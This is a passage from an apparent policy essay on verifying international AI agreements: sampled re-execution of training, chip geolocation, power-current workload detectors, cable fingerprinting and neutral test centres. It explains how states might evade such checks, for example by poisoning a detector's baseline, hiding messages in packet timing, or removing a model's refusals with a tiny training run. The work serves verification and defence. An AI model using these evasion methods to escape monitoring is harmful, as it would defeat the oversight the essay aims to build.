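The fingerprint must also cover the surrounding software, such as filters and tools, to guard against the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues describe.

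These certificates would not cover a copy of the model running on ordinary chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes chips that would permanently accept only approved system software, so that their owner could not turn off the record of what the chips ran. A limited system for certifying a model's history already exists, but a complete and tamper-resistant one does not.

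### Rechecking samples of training

A government may want to know how a developer trained a model, for instance whether it used prohibited data on pathogens. During training, the developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, record the data and settings used between them, and give the inspectors digital fingerprints of the copies and records. The inspectors would later choose some of the intervals at random. For each one, a trusted group of computers would start from the earlier saved copy, repeat the recorded training, and check that the result matched the next copy.

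The developer has to hand over the fingerprints before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. Otherwise it could prepare accurate records only for those segments.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this method for commercial customers, in which a protected area repeats blocks of work. The checker compares fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the records, then compares the numbers to confirm that the calculation was right. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so the check has to allow a small margin, but a developer might hide real changes in a margin that is too wide. Because the checker can examine each block separately, several machines can share the work.

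If a fraction *f* of the recorded segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, provided the total is much larger than the sample, so the method suits very large training runs. Rarer cheating takes more checks to catch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of records were false.

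The formula assumes that the inspectors recognise every false segment they check. If they recognised only half, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of success when 1% of segments were false. Removing a model's refusals may take so little training that it occupies only one segment in 10,000, and 300 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding it even if the inspectors recognised every false segment. The calculation does not cover an undeclared site, which contributes no segments to the record.

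The computers that repeat the work handle the developer's weights, data and code, so they must be secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes dividing control of the building. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers in an inner room. The developer's side would control an outer room, block radio signals, supervise the operators and search them when they left. The inspectors could then trust the calculation, and the developer could limit what left the building. The developer would still rely on its guards to resist bribery, as it already does at its own data centres.

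### Counting chips and measuring current

Checks on declared work are of limited value if a country can hide enough chips to do other work elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to locate chips. In one, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The inspectors could start at once, but they would have to enter the buildings.

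Alternatively, chips could answer signals from servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The reply time reveals only the chip's general location. But a host that extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

Inspectors also have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an agreement that sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and specifies which types of chip to track. The paper leaves the threshold open and considers only specialised AI chips. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable. A country that trained a model on many small collections of these cards might escape a system designed for large data centres.

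A sensor outside a declared chip can help check what the chip is doing, because different kinds of work draw electricity in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software was trained only on current from declared work, such as answering prompts or idling, and flagged anything different.

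The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

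The method also depends on an honest initial recording. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one form of hidden training. It still recognised undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so an inspector who checked it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working.

Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026 in which researchers trained detection software on examples of prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98%, but detection fell below 50% for some disguised training that the software had not been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with a second test. Kimpson's own experiment used a very small model on one chip, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector, so a government with months to practise would be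 harder to catch.

### Monitoring the cables

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on each cable would take fingerprints of all the data passing through and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The inspectors could later choose some at random, and the host would have to produce the original data in a protected facility. If the data matched the fingerprints and the declared work accounted for it, the inspectors would have evidence that the results of hidden work were not leaving the data centre.

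A host might hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of the packets' labels. The device would even out the timing and rewrite those parts, using random numbers that the two sides generated together so that neither could choose them. A glass component would split the light carrying the fingerprints and give the host an identical copy, so that the host could check that nothing else was reaching the inspectors.

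This design avoids the argument over who makes the chip, because the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. It still requires someone to watch the building for hidden cables or transmitters, so it reduces site access without ending it. The host also has to store a huge amount of data for as long as the agreement requires. The device would not detect a secret training run if the results stayed in the building, as they might if an army planned to use the model there.

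*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips, instead of recording the data. In its example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. The chips could still run a model that answers users in text, but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment and make sure nobody changed it, but would not need to see any code.

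### A test centre in a third country

Many of these methods need a computer that neither rival controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would help to build, inspect and guard. Normally, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side could be allowed to erase or destroy the memory if it feared an attack. A protected computer inside would check the developer's files against fingerprints taken earlier, run the hidden tests, release the results and erase the files.

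A shared centre would also concentrate the risk, because a single theft might expose both one country's best model and the other's secret questions about weapons. The government hosting the centre could seize it, cut its power or restrict visitors. Harack and colleagues suggest using several centres in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close its centre. But each extra centre that received the weights would be another target for thieves.

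They think construction could start immediately, but the main security problems have no publicly known solution. A centre with no outside connections would be harder to attack but also harder for the two governments to monitor. Singapore, a possible host, has experience testing models with American and British institutes, but Beijing might count that against it.

The weights would also have to cross a border, which export controls in either country might prevent. Both governments would probably find it easier to approve a sealed room in the developer's country, with the other side's computers inside, than to send their best models abroad.

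Armies have another reason to refuse, because the location of a military data centre may be secret. Harack and colleagues describe a speculative solution in which both sides inspect computers in a shipping container and seal it, and the owner then moves it to an undisclosed place. Sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. The other side might still locate the container by setting off a small earth tremor and noting when the sensors detected it. If a chip broke, the owner might have to bring the whole container back for inspection.

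### What exists and what rivals could build together

| Method | Furthest public progress by late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Prototype with a small model, and a trial with UK AISI and Anthropic | Chips that rival states both trust |
| Rechecking training | Published methods | A secure group of computers for repeating the work |
| Measuring current | Experiment on one GPU | Tests on thousands of chips against an adaptive opponent |
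| Cable monitoring | Detailed design | A working device |
| Neutral test centre | Proposal | A site, a host and adequate security |

The main proposals differ over how soon these gaps could close. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the AI chip in as little as several months of concentrated work, though showing that a hostile government could not defeat such a device would probably take longer than designing it. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years.

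*Verifying International Agreements on AI* emphasises redundancy more, describing six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, monitors on networks, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. States could probably evade the first three until researchers made substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Governments might start with these three and add the devices later.

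*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. This is probably true of counting chips, but relying on access revives the dispute over site visits that the technology was supposed to avoid. David Sacks's claim that the United States could not verify Chinese commitments is therefore strong at present for secret or military systems, but weaker for a test of a declared commercial model.

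Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on verification suits rivals better than joint evaluations do. An evaluation may uncover new abilities or reveal what a government knows about biological weapons. Verification usually confirms a claim the other side has already made, so it need not reveal much more. But a partner in this research might learn about weaknesses in the other's data centres, or insert a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

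American and Chinese researchers could reduce the risk further by building their first sealed test around GLM-5.2 or Llama, whose weights are already public. Each side could then try to steal the model or forge its score without endangering a real secret. Their intelligence agencies might still withhold their best attack methods, so even if a device survived the trial, both sides should have only limited trust in it with a secret model.
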